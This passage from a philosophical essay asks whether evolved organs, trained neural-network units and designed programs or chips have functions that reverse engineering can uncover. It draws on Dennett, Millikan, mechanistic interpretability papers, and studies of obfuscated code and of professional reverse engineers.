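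But the links do not show that a population will ever reach this state. In the sickle-cell example, the frequencies have stopped changing although most people do not have the best combination. This is consistent with Grafen's proof, because a mutation that protected against malaria without causing sickle-cell disease could still spread. Critics point out that a biologist who predicts an animal's behaviour by working out the best strategy has to assume that this strategy arose and that selection was strong enough to spread it, neither of which the links establish.

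Peter Hammerstein is more hopeful, and compares an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetics may hold it at one stop for a long time, as with the sickle-cell gene, but a new mutation can start it moving again. It can stay for good only at a stop where no available strategy would do better, and the environment may change before it gets there. Birch suggests looking for maximisation principles that hold only under stated conditions, and then showing that particular traits evolved under those conditions. On this approach, biologists need evidence about the history of a wing or a kidney before they can claim that selection optimised it.

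Samir Okasha adds in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that it makes sense to treat an evolved thing as an agent only if its parts share one goal. Most animals roughly meet this condition, because their genes mostly reach the next generation by the same route and with the same chance. But male house mice that carry one copy of a block of genes called the *t* haplotype can pass it to 90 per cent or more of their offspring instead of half, even though males with two copies are sterile. The haplotype is there because of this advantage in transmission, so it would be a mistake to explain it by how it helps the mouse. Okasha is much more doubtful about treating natural selection itself as an agent, as Dennett does with Mother Nature, than about treating organisms as agents.

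In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) agrees with the geneticist Richard Lewontin that no theoretical principle guarantees that selection will optimise. Dennett is replying to Ringen, who had argued that optimality principles predict how a kind of snail will respond to parasites that castrate it. In Dennett's view, they predict only that the best response either will evolve or won't. If it doesn't, the parasites may wipe out the snails and die out with them, or the two may continue indefinitely in a semi-stable cycle.

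### What engineers do that selection cannot

Engineers can make a machine worse for a while to improve it later, but natural selection has no foresight. Each step generally has to leave a gene's chances of being passed on at least as good as before. Selection also works only on variations of what already exists. In mammals, the nerve that controls most of the muscles of the larynx runs down the neck into the chest, loops around a large artery and climbs back up. The route was short in fish-like ancestors that had no neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long, but apparently no small, harmless change to the embryo would move the nerve to the other side of the artery. An investigator who assumed that a competent designer had laid out the nerve would look for an advantage in the detour and find none.

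Dennett thinks that engineers differ from selection only in degree. Some engineers are dull and stick to their habits. They will use a good solution if it occurs to them, but it may not. This is a fair point about the quality of the results, but it is less convincing about foresight, since even a dull engineer can plan a new route for a cable.

Dennett concedes that few evolved systems have the insulated, single-function parts that human engineers prefer. Drawing on Douglas Hofstadter, he contrasts two ways of organising a large job. A bureaucracy decides which posts it needs and then fills them, whereas an opportunistic organiser takes whoever turns up and finds them something to do, often several things. Someone who takes apart a system organised the second way may find parts with no single function, just as one person might cook, keep the accounts and drive the van.

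Maarten Boudry and Massimo Pigliucci make a broader case against engineering metaphors in *The Mismeasure of Machine* (2013). They accept that biologists can hardly think about adaptations without the notion of design, and that assuming optimality helps generate hypotheses. They object mainly to applying these metaphors to genes and molecules. A genome is not a blueprint, because a single gene can affect many features of the body, and a feature can depend on many genes and on the environment in which the organism develops. They therefore think that working back from a desired feature to the genes that would produce it is probably intractable for all but the simplest features. As support, they cite synthetic biology, the attempt to engineer living things, where researchers have often made more progress by letting selection search for a suitable genome, or by borrowing pieces from existing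 organisms, than by designing from scratch.

Simon gave a reason to expect some separation of parts even without a designer. In his example, two watchmakers make watches of 1,000 parts each. One builds each watch in a single run, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls apart. The other makes stable units of ten parts and then joins these together, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, the first will take about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex organisms might likewise evolve sooner by way of stable units. But the argument doesn't show that each unit will have only one function, so a biologist who can separate the units still has to find out how many functions each one has.

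### The objection that nobody intended anything

Some critics think that reverse engineering makes no sense without an engineer. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij adopt a definition of it as extracting know-how from something that people made. They argue that because nobody intentionally engineered the mind, inferences that work on artefacts fail in cognitive science. They compare the study of the mind with European attempts to copy Chinese porcelain and Soviet copies of an IBM computer. In both cases the copyists relied partly on industrial espionage to narrow down the possibilities, which cognitive scientists cannot do. People who copy computer hardware also have strong grounds for expecting separable modules, because they know how engineers work.

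Guest and colleagues say in a footnote that if evolution has something like intent, there seems to be no sensible way to discern it. They list Boudry and Pigliucci as supporters of the idea that it does, which is odd because Boudry and Pigliucci's *The Mismeasure of Machine* is so critical of engineering metaphors. Guest and colleagues think cognitive scientists who say they are reverse engineering the mind are really doing ordinary science, in which they analyse a capacity in theory and then build a model of that analysis.

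This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "reverse engineering". If the term applies by definition only to things that people made, then biologists do not do it, but an organ's structure may still be good evidence of what the organ is for. A thick wire was informative because a careful designer would seldom fit one without need, not because of intent as such, and selection can produce the same kind of pattern. If thick fur spreads where winters are cold and disappears where they are warm, then it is evidence that keeping warm mattered to an animal's ancestors, even though nobody intended it.

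In a thought experiment of Dennett's, Martian biologists receive a laying hen, a Pekingese dog, a barn swallow and a cheetah, and have to work out which of them breeders had shaped. The hen's neglect of its eggs might reveal that it was bred. But the swallow's habit of nesting in buildings could suggest that it was a pet, and the cheetah shares some features that breeders have patiently encouraged in greyhounds. All the biologists whom Dennett asked agreed that there are no sure marks of artificial selection. If they are right, inferring from a cheetah's legs that they are for running fast is about as justified as inferring this from a greyhound's, though only the greyhound had breeders who wanted it to be fast.

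The point about espionage is harder to answer. Guest and colleagues argue that a computer's functions do not determine its parts, since endlessly many different machines could run the same programs. Selection may give us reason to think that memory is useful, and may even explain why, but it does not explain how the brain stores anything. An engineer at Raytheon can fill that gap by knowing how General Electric usually builds things. Biologists can compare related species, or interfere with a part and watch the effects, but they have no engineer's habits to draw on.

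### Whether nature's purposes have definite answers

Dennett and Millikan both think that selection gives organs and mental states their purposes, but disagree about how definite these purposes are. For Dennett, a biologist interprets an organism much as a critic interprets a text. The biologist has to assume good design to begin interpreting, and then looks for the purpose that makes most sense of the organism. If two interpretations do equally well, there may be no deeper fact to decide between them. Dennett thinks we cannot make sense of functions until we "abandon the idea that there has to be one, determinate, right answer".

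In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan replies that the history of selection determines what a part is for, even if no one can discover that history. Millikan traces the disagreement to a theory of language and thought associated with W. V. Quine, on which the meaning of one belief depends on the meanings of many others. An interpreter can then reinterpret one belief and compensate by reinterpreting the rest, so several complete interpretations fit equally well. Millikan argues that even if this theory holds for people, it cannot apply to natural selection, which involves nothing like beliefs or reasoning. Doubt about what one organ is for therefore need not spread to the others.

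Some functions are still unclear on Millikan's view, but only locally. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate. A trait's usefulness may also change as ice ages come and go, leaving it with a form that suits neither warm nor cold climates very well. The best-known case is the frog, which flicks its tongue at small dark moving things that are usually flies. Millikan denies that the signal from the frog's eye is for detecting dark specks, because the target's being nutritious, rather than its being a dark speck, plays a direct part in how a successful flick leads to more frogs. But there is no principled way to say whether the signal is about flies, food or certain proteins.

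Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, agrees with Dennett that a purely physical description would miss real patterns in natural selection. But he finds that the notion of Mother Nature's beliefs adds nothing to the explanation, since she simply does what she "desires" to do. A biologist can say that an enzyme spread because it corrected errors without adding that nature believed it would. This removes one reason for treating natural selection as a mind whose purposes are open to interpretation, but it doesn't settle how definite those purposes are.

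The difference matters in cases like the plates of the stegosaurus, which may have been for defence or regulating temperature. If Millikan is right, there is a fact about which effects made the plates spread, even if no fossil will ever reveal it. Sober's toy supports this, because whether a small red ball would have fallen through is not a matter of interpretation. Over millions of years, though, both effects may have contributed in changing proportions. A complete record of every stegosaurus would show how much each effect contributed and when, but might not show that one of them was *the* function. Dennett is more persuasive about whether the plates had a single function than about the history of their selection.

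### Which of the designer's premises selection supplies

The argument from a rational designer began with a goal. Natural selection provides a substitute, because some variants leave more descendants than others. If a trait spread because of one of its effects, that effect is what the trait is for. But this substitute is less unified than a client's brief, since selection acts on the *t* haplotype as well as on the mouse that carries it, and it can favour defectors even when their spread leaves everyone worse off.

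The designer also had to know which means would serve the goal. Selection works only by trial, so it misses good variants that never arise or that die out by chance. Trials do have one advantage over a designer's beliefs, which can be wrong. A designer can add a useless part believing that it works, as the makers of the Babylonian vessels may have done, but a trait that spread because of an effect must have had that effect, at least in the environment of the time.

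Designers have a reason to leave out useless parts because they add cost, and natural selection similarly tends to remove useless parts that reduce an organism's reproduction enough. In a population with *N* breeding members, chance outweighs selection when a part reduces its bearer's offspring by less than a fraction of about 1/(2*N*), which is one in 20,000 for 10,000 breeders. Eyes take a lot of energy to grow and run, and fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost them. A short stretch of DNA with no function takes a mammal almost no energy to keep and can stay indefinitely. An organ that takes a lot of energy is therefore much better evidence of a function than one that takes little.

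Natural selection gives the least support to the remaining premise, that the analyst can find out what constraints the designer worked under. Biologists seldom know which variants arose and failed, or what the environment was like when a trait spread. The engineers divided their machines into insulated parts because their knowledge was limited, and selection is under no similar constraint. A biologist therefore has better grounds for thinking that a kidney does something useful than for thinking that it does only one thing, or does it in the best possible way.

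## Whether training gives the parts of a neural network functions

Unlike a kidney, a neural network has engineers, but they didn't design most of what is inside it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." They reason that nobody wrote a blueprint for how the network should do its task, and that the people who train it typically don't know how it does the task.

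The slogan is right about the weights but not about the whole system. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what engineers typically fix before training starts: the number of layers, the number of units in each, how the units connect, the simple function each unit applies, the training objective, and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Engineers usually choose the training examples as well. They design all of this in the ordinary sense, so an analyst can ask about it as Raytheon's engineers asked about the widget. A layer might have 512 units because smaller layers did worse in tests, or because that was all the company's chips could hold.

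The engineers who train a neural network can't say what a particular weight is for. Suppose that a company trains a network to label photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Foragers tend to photograph edible mushrooms in baskets and poisonous ones in the ground, so during training one unit comes to respond to wicker and raise the score for "edible". The engineers don't know that this unit exists. A user then photographs a poisonous death cap in a basket, and the wicker unit causes the network to label it edible. Whether the unit is malfunctioning depends on whether it has a function, and on what could have given it one.

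### How gradient descent differs from selection

The company could have trained its network by generate-and-test, making random changes to the weights and keeping those that reduced the errors. In gradient descent, the computer calculates each change from the existing network's errors, so there is no rival version to compare.

The calculation is simple for the weight *v* that connects the wicker unit to the score for "edible". Let *a* be the unit's output, which is 1 if the photograph shows a basket and 0 if it doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to "edible", and let *y* be 1 if the label says "edible" and 0 if it says "poisonous". With the usual measure of error for this kind of task, the slope for one photograph is

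∂*L*/∂*v* = *a* × (*p* − *y*)

Suppose there are 200 photographs, 100 of edible mushrooms and 100 of poisonous ones, and baskets appear in 80 of the edible group and 5 of the poisonous group. Early in training, the network gives every photograph a *p* of 0.5. Photographs without baskets add nothing to the slope, because their *a* is 0. The average slope is therefore (80 × −0.5 + 5 × 0.5)/200, or about −0.19. Because the slope is negative, gradient descent raises *v*. It keeps changing *v* until the average *p* for photographs with baskets reaches 80/85, or about 0.94, the proportion of them that show edible mushrooms.

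Donald Campbell's scheme for evolution required blind variation, and the changes gradient descent makes to a network's weights are not blind. But for small steps, blind variation with selection moves the weights in the same direction on average. If the computer adds a small random amount to every weight, drawn from the same bell curve, and keeps only the changes that reduce the error, the average of the kept changes is a step straight down the slope. In a network with *n* weights, an average trial achieves only about 0.4/√*n* of what a gradient step of the same size would. With a million weights, one gradient step achieves as much as about 2,500 trials.

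The blindness of mutation probably doesn't matter to a selected-effect account. If mutations for stronger hearts had arisen more often in animals with weak ones, hearts would still have spread because they pumped blood. A more serious difference is that gradient descent makes each change because of what it *would* do, whereas a selected-effect function is something that earlier parts actually did. This difference matters most at the start of training. After a thousand steps, the wicker unit has been reducing errors for some time, and *v* stays high because a lower value would increase them. If the engineers switched to photographs in which baskets appeared with poisonous mushrooms, further training would lower *v* again.

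If they merely removed every photograph with a basket, *v* would not change, because *a* would always be 0. Plain gradient descent doesn't remove unused weights, so they can remain indefinitely, like useless DNA. Many developers add a penalty for large weights, which slowly shrinks those that don't reduce the error enough to offset it. So whether an analyst can expect unused parts to disappear depends partly on whether the engineers added such a penalty.

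Gradient descent also changes all the weights at once, although it calculates the slope for each weight as if the other weights would stay fixed. Suppose that the error is (1 − *u* − *v*)² and both weights start at 0, so the error is 1. With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent raises each weight to 1. Either change alone would have removed the error, but together they leave it at 1. Smaller steps avoid this. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises to 0.2 and the error falls to 0.36, though this fall still results from both changes together.

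In one respect, plain gradient descent supports claims about the functions of individual parts better than natural selection does. A useless gene can spread because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. In plain gradient descent, each weight has its own slope, so a weight that makes no difference to the error doesn't change. But the slope measures a weight's total effect on the error and can't separate effects that always occur together. If every basket in the training photographs is brown, training gives no reason to say that a unit that responds to them is for detecting wicker rather than brown wicker.

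### Retention without reproduction

Hearts got their function through reproduction, but a network doesn't reproduce during training. The philosopher Justin Garson argues for a version of the selected-effect account that doesn't require reproduction, only that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do. For example, a developing brain forms more connections between neurons than it keeps. Their activity partly determines which ones survive, so a surviving connection can have a function even though it has no descendants.

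Garson requires a population in order to exclude cases like pebbles on a beach. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks that hardness has a function in a pebble. Since one pebble's survival makes no difference to another's, the pebbles are not a population in his sense. The parts of a network arguably are. If some other unit already picked out the edible mushrooms by their gills, *p* would be close to *y* for every photograph, the slope for *v* would be close to zero, and the wicker unit would never have gained much influence. The fit isn't perfect, because a brain connection that loses out disappears, while training turns a unit that loses out into something else.

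Developers also often train several networks and release the one that scores best in tests. This is ordinary selection among rivals, but it can explain only the features on which the networks differed. If they all had a wicker unit, this selection doesn't explain why the released network has one.

In Millikan's theory, an item can have a derived function, which it gets from the function of whatever produced it. A training program seems to be the right kind of producer, since engineers wrote it to reduce errors by producing suitable weights. The wicker unit would then have the function of reducing errors on mushroom photographs, whether or not anything in training resembles natural selection.

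### Functions from the history of training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) hold that training is a form of selection that gives a network's internal states functions. They ask whether anything inside a large language model, a network that produces text, can be about dogs or rainstorms rather than just about words. They need functions because a representation must be able to be wrong. Carrying information is not enough, since smoke carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it. If a state has the function of carrying information, however, it can fail to do so.

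The selected-effect theory of function in *The Vector Grounding Problem* fits training fairly well, because it allows a feature to get its function by persisting through learning in an individual, as well as through natural selection. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say instead that carrying the information must have helped "the system's persistence and/or reproduction". Taken literally, this fits badly, because the computer goes on adjusting the same network however many mistakes the network makes, and only the states inside it may fail to survive.

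A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word or piece of a word, which concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of its states also have functions that concern the world. Their best argument comes from a later phase of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the computer adjusts the model to favour the kind they prefer. If people judge only by which answer is more truthful, the adjustments will strengthen whatever internal states help the model to produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They are more tentative about models trained only to predict text, though they think this training may be enough to give states such functions in formal domains. For instance, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces.

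Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, objects that engineers also tune the settings of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves well, and asks how training a network differs. In both cases, people judge what counts as success. But a defender of the view can accept that the controller's settings have functions for the same reason the network's parts do.

On this view the wicker unit has a function, but it is less clear what that function is. If the unit is for detecting wicker, it is working as it should when it responds to the basket under the death cap, and the harm comes from a change in circumstances, as when a hedgehog rolls into a ball in front of a car. If the unit is for indicating edible mushrooms, its response to the death cap is a mistake, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* would count as a malfunction. Millikan's treatment of the frog favours the second reading,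 because the unit's influence grew only where baskets went with edible mushrooms. But the training error fell whenever the network's answer matched the *label*, and would have done so even if the labels had been wrong. The unit's connection to real edibility therefore depends on whether the photographs were labelled correctly.

### Functions from people's intentions

A mushroom app is also an artefact, and there are other theories of what gives artefacts their functions. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) mentions accounts based on designers' intentions, users' practices and goals, causal roles, and histories of selection and use. These accounts usually agree about a hammer, whose maker and owner both want it to drive nails, but they disagree about the parts inside a neural network.

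In the 2024 paper *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, Hurshman argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. This summary comes from *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper that disputes the conclusion. General Electric's engineers could intend a heavy wire to carry surges because they knew about the wire. Nobody at the mushroom company has thought about the wicker unit, so nobody can have intended it to do anything. Judged only by intentions, the unit is neither functioning nor malfunctioning when it responds to the death cap's basket. The app as a whole has still failed to do what the company intended.

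*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that intentions can give a component a function indirectly. Ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but the paper argues that forming these structures was the minerals' function because the Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea.

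The paper's general account follows the same pattern. A system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function. Training history is irrelevant on this account, so a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text. The parts that help it answer correctly have functions too.

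This resembles Cummins's causal-role function, except that people's purposes fix which capacity of the system matters. The paper argues that this is an advantage because the system is then *supposed* to do what people use it for, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning, not just playing a different causal role. It accepts that functions based on training history also allow for malfunction. Its main argument against them is that mechanistic interpretability researchers want to predict failures and make models more useful, so they care about the tasks people use a network for now, which may differ from what training favoured.

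Whether a unit in the mushroom app has a deployment function depends on whether it contributes to the app's purpose. Suppose that users put everything they pick into a basket before photographing it. The wicker unit is then always active and carries no information about which mushrooms are safe. It contributes nothing to the app's purpose, so it has no deployment function and cannot malfunction, even when it helps to poison someone. This is awkward for an account meant to identify faulty parts, because parts that never help cannot count as faulty. If users instead mostly photograph poisonous mushrooms in the ground, as the foragers did, the unit usually helps, so it has a function and its response to the death cap is a malfunction. The same unit with the same weights can therefore gain or lose its function as users change their habits. A defender might accept this, since a doorstop also stops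 being a doorstop when nobody uses it as one.

Designers, deployers and users may also want different things. Under the paper's definition, someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails gives it the deployment function of writing them. A component that recognises fraud and triggers a refusal then serves the developer's purpose but obstructs the user's. The definition gives neither purpose priority, so an analyst who says the component is working properly has to specify whose purpose they are judging it by.

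### Explaining the network by causal roles

Kästner and Crook start from how scientists explain complex systems. They think that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into parts with separate roles, locating those parts, interfering with them and seeing what changes. The aim is to describe a network's functional organisation, that is, what its relevant components do and how they work together.

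One example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone if they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. The researchers also found neurons in the network that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. This explanation refers only to what the neurons do, so it would be just as good if nobody knew how OpenAI had trained CLIP or what anyone wanted it for.

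The same analysis applies to the wicker unit, which detects wicker and raises the score for "edible" whether the basket holds chanterelles or death caps. The unit is functioning relative to the capacity to produce the app's answers, right or wrong. Calling it faulty requires a separate standard, such as the user's wish to avoid poisonous mushrooms. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) brings in such a standard when it treats networks as having a "teleological function" and argues that researchers must take a network apart to assess whether it fulfils that function.

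Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test of an explanation doesn't mention purpose either. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate steps it describes closely match the activity in the network's layers, so an explanation can give the right outputs and still not be faithful.

It is harder to avoid attributing a purpose to a component once researchers say what it *represents*. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that many researchers explain networks by their "features", which treats parts of the network as representations whose function is to encode information about something outside the network. The researchers then need to explain why a state represents cats and not, say, cat-shaped things. A list of everything that activates the state won't settle this, because it will include mistakes as well as successes.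 Calling a unit a "wicker detector" may therefore already involve a claim about what it is supposed to detect.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one, and the best division of a network may depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs or detect deception. This is easy to accept if functions are causal roles, which always depend on what the investigator wants to explain. It is harder to reconcile with the view that training confers functions, since what happened in training does not depend on anyone's interests.

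The history of training can be useful even to a researcher who cares only about how the network performs now. An engineer who knows only the wicker unit's causal role knows enough to remove it, but couldn't infer from that role, or from the purposes of the app's users, that the unit is there because of a coincidence in the training photographs. An engineer who knows about the coincidence has a reason to check for units that respond to other things that often appear with edible mushrooms, such as knives and kitchen tables.

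## Tests on machines and programs that people designed

When people have designed a system, somebody usually knows what its parts are for, so researchers can give the finished system to an analyst and check the analyst's answers. They couldn't do this with the wicker unit, because nobody at the mushroom company could tell an engineer whether an explanation of it was right. With computer programs, researchers can also vary how much the designer helps the analyst, because a programmer can write a program in many ways without changing what it does.

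### Readers who expect every line to have a reason

In *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (1982), Soloway and Ehrlich reported an experiment in which programmers had to fill in a missing line of a short program without knowing what the program was for. The program looped ten times, each time taking a number N, changing its sign if it was negative, and printing its square root. The missing line gave N its value. It could have asked the user to type a number or calculated one, for instance by adding 1 to the previous value of N.

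If N only ever went up by 1, it would never be negative, and the check for negative numbers would be pointless. Soloway and Ehrlich think that experienced programmers follow an unwritten rule to include only necessary code, and expect other programmers to do the same. Raytheon's engineers assume almost exactly the same thing about General Electric. The experienced programmers in the study mostly had the user type the number, as expected.

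A second version of the program set N to 0 before the loop began. That line is pointless if the user then types in a value, and the check is pointless if the user doesn't, so one of the two lines has to break the rule. Novices became significantly less likely to have the user type the number. Experienced programmers mostly kept their answer but took longer to reach it. The novices took about the same time on both versions. The experts had been faster than them on the first but were significantly slower on the second, apparently because only the experts noticed that something in the program had no reason to be there.

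A year later, Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold, in *Reading a Program Is Like Reading a Story (Well, Almost)*, tested students who had done at least two semesters of programming. The program they used averages the numbers a user types in, and the user types 99999 to stop. An ordinary version starts the total at 0 and skips the 99999. An unusual version adds the 99999 to the total, but starts the total at −99999 so that the two cancel out. It also counts the 99999 as an entry, so the count has to start at −1. If the user types 4, 6 and 99999, the total comes to 10 and the count to 2, which gives the correct average of 5. Starting the count at 0 would give 3.33.

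The missing line set the starting count. Of the 47 students who saw the ordinary version, 37 got it right, compared with 3 of the 44 who saw the unusual version. Correct answers took an average of 2.26 minutes on the ordinary version and 3.98 minutes on the unusual one. Yet the unusual version was shorter and, by standard measures of complexity, easier.

The programmer who wrote the unusual program met every condition in the argument from a rational designer. The program had a goal, its method worked and every line did something, but few programmers would choose that method. Most of the students presumably started the count at 0 because programs usually do. A designer's competence is therefore not enough to make a design readable. This supports Lewens's suggestion that people find it easy to infer a purpose mainly when they share the designer's habits. *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*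 (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) divided these habits into "plans", which are stock pieces of program for common jobs, and conventions for putting the pieces together. Two further studies supported the division.

### Code that its owner wants to keep obscure

Some companies obfuscate their programs, which means changing the code to make it harder to understand without changing what the program does. They do this to stop customers from cheating in a game or getting a paid service for less. In *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency*, Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues (2013) tested two obfuscation methods in five experiments with 74 students. The students worked on a racing game and a chat program, each with a little over 1,000 lines of code. They answered two questions about how each program worked, such as how many pixels wide the entrance to the refuelling area was.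 Then they tried to make two changes, such as stopping the car from using up fuel, and the researchers tested whether the changes worked.

One method, renaming, replaces the programmers' names for things with random ones, so that a variable called "fuel" might become "x41q". The names don't affect any of the program's operations. The other method adds false branches, which contain random, faulty code and never run. The condition that controls each one always turns out the same way, but a reader can't easily tell this. Adding false branches more than tripled the length of both programs.

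| Students | Versions compared | Successful changes | Average minutes per correct answer about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 master's | Plain / renamed | 15 of 18 / 8 of 20 | 7.4 / 19.0 |
| 22 PhD | Plain / renamed | 33 of 38 / 24 of 40 | 4.8 / 12.5 |
| 16 master's | Plain / false branches | 21 of 32 / 22 of 28 | 4.2 / 5.2 |
| 13 master's | Renamed / false branches | 6 of 8 / 9 of 12 | 19.3 / 17.8 |
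| 13 bachelor's | Renamed / false branches | 0 of 17 / 2 of 21 | 32.9 / 17.9 |

Students took about two and a half times as long to work out what the renamed code did, and they succeeded at fewer changes. Renaming had no significant effect on how many questions they got right, so they could still find the information if they spent longer looking. Even the best students slowed down. On one change to the racing game, the fastest PhD student with the plain code needed 1 minute, while the fastest with the renamed code needed 10.

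The false branches had much less effect. Students took about three minutes longer to make each successful change, but they succeeded just as often. They also took about a minute longer per question, which could easily be chance. Direct comparisons between renamed code and false branches are less clear. The bachelor's students answered questions much more slowly with renamed code, but the master's students did not.

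These results are surprising if analysts depend mainly on the assumption that a design has no idle parts. False branches fill a program with idle parts, yet the students coped fairly well, perhaps because they could run the program and see which branches it took. Running it doesn't recover the original variable names, however. A programmer who calls a variable "fuel" tells later readers what it is for, and renaming the variable removes only that information. So some of the apparent success of reverse engineering on ordinary programs comes from reading the designer's labels, which an analyst of a kidney or a trained network doesn't have.

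A later experiment tested programs that break the assumption that each part has one job. *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Ceccato, Tonella and Tiella, 2016) used a method that merges separate variables into one, so a reader who works out what the merged variable does in one place may know only part of its role. Students attacking two C programs made a sixth as many successful attacks per unit of time when variables were merged. On this evidence, the parts with several functions that Dennett expects in evolved systems are a serious obstacle even when a person designed everything else. But the programs and students differed between the studies, so the results don't show that merging hinders attackers more than renaming does.

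The 2013 experiments used students rather than professional attackers, and the tasks tested only whether they knew what the code did. Someone can stop the car from using fuel by finding the line that reduces the fuel level, without knowing whether the designers made cars refuel to add tactics to the race or to make it last longer.

### What professional reverse engineers do

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, watched 16 experienced reverse engineers repeat a recent job. Eleven looked for security flaws, four analysed malicious software and one did both. They generally worked from the finished program, without source code, documentation or contact with its developers.

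All 16 engineers began by getting an overview of the program. Fifteen listed the pieces of text inside it and the standard system functions it used. One man ran a program, saw a pop-up message about the limits of the free version, and searched the code for the message's words, because he expected to find the licence check near them. The engineers then scanned the most promising parts for familiar patterns, and finally did small experiments to answer particular questions. Once they had the answers, they usually went back to scanning. None of them read more than 50 lines of code one by one.

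Small clues could be enough to show what a piece of code was for. An engineer puzzled by a short function in a card game noticed that it counted from 0 to 51 and guessed that it handled a deck of cards. Another variable, called "hold", ran from 0 to 4, which suggested a poker hand, and he stopped analysing the function there. Someone who had never played cards would have learnt very little from the same numbers, as with the "H" on Lewens's oil rig.

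The engineers also knew which parts the programmers had not written. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, adds routine instructions of its own. One engineer recognised some of these at the start of a function and skipped them. Another avoided any function that the rest of the program used a hundred times, because it was probably an error check added by the compiler. In both cases, looking for the programmer's reasons would have wasted time.

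One engineer read most code through a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like source code but sometimes makes mistakes. He checked its output by assuming that the programmers had written sensible code. When the output seemed to contain an endless loop, he concluded that the decompiler was wrong, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd". This assumption is useful for finding decompiler errors, but it is riskier for people whose job is to find programmers' mistakes, and they presumably have to drop it when a flaw seems likely.

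People who write malicious software don't want others to understand it, but their efforts to hide things can also be informative. One engineer saw a call to a system function that programmers often use to conceal what else a program calls, and inferred that this program had something to hide. A hostile designer still has goals and chooses means that serve them, so an analyst can assume that the designer is rational without assuming that the designer is helpful.

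Fourteen of the 16 reverse engineers renamed variables as they worked, restoring the kind of information that obfuscation removes. Thirteen tested their guesses by running the program under chosen conditions to see whether it did what they expected. One, who suspected that some malware used the Blowfish encryption method, ran the malware and a public version of Blowfish on a file of zeros and compared the results to see whether the malware's developers had modified Blowfish.

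Votipka and colleagues did not check whether the engineers' conclusions were correct, and the engineers chose which jobs to show, so we can't use the study to estimate how often professionals are right. The study does show that they form hypotheses from assumptions about the designer and look for evidence elsewhere. An analyst who works this way is less likely to assign a purpose to every part, because some of the hypotheses will fail.

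### A processor studied as if it were a brain

People who analyze hardware may have to identify its parts before they can ask what the parts do. The Visual6502 team did this for a version of the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits, partly by hand and partly with software. They mapped all 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up the processor, and built a simulation good enough to run old video games.

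Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used this simulation to test whether standard methods for studying brains would lead to anything like the description engineers already have of how a processor works. In that description, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits the instruction needs, such as those that add two numbers. It keeps numbers in small stores called registers. The adding circuits are made of simpler circuits called logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

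Neuroscientists sometimes damage part of an animal's brain to see what the animal can no longer do. In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied this method to a processor. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 transistors stopped only one or two of the games. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might be tempted to conclude that some of those transistors were specifically for Donkey Kong.

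No transistor in the processor was designed for Donkey Kong, because the game came out in 1981, six years after the processor. The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits that any program might use. Suppose one of them helps to carry a digit when the processor adds large numbers. Removing it will stop only the games that add large numbers as they start, so whether Donkey Kong needs that transistor depends on which sums the game does.

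The label also fails as a causal-role function. That the game does not start without the part shows that the part contributes somehow, but not what it does. A car likewise won't start without its spark plugs, fuel pump or ignition key, though each does something different.

An analyst could also mistake the transistors whose removal made no difference, about 45 per cent of the chip, for useless parts. Space on a chip was expensive in 1975, so it is much more likely that most of them do something that these three games did not use when they started.

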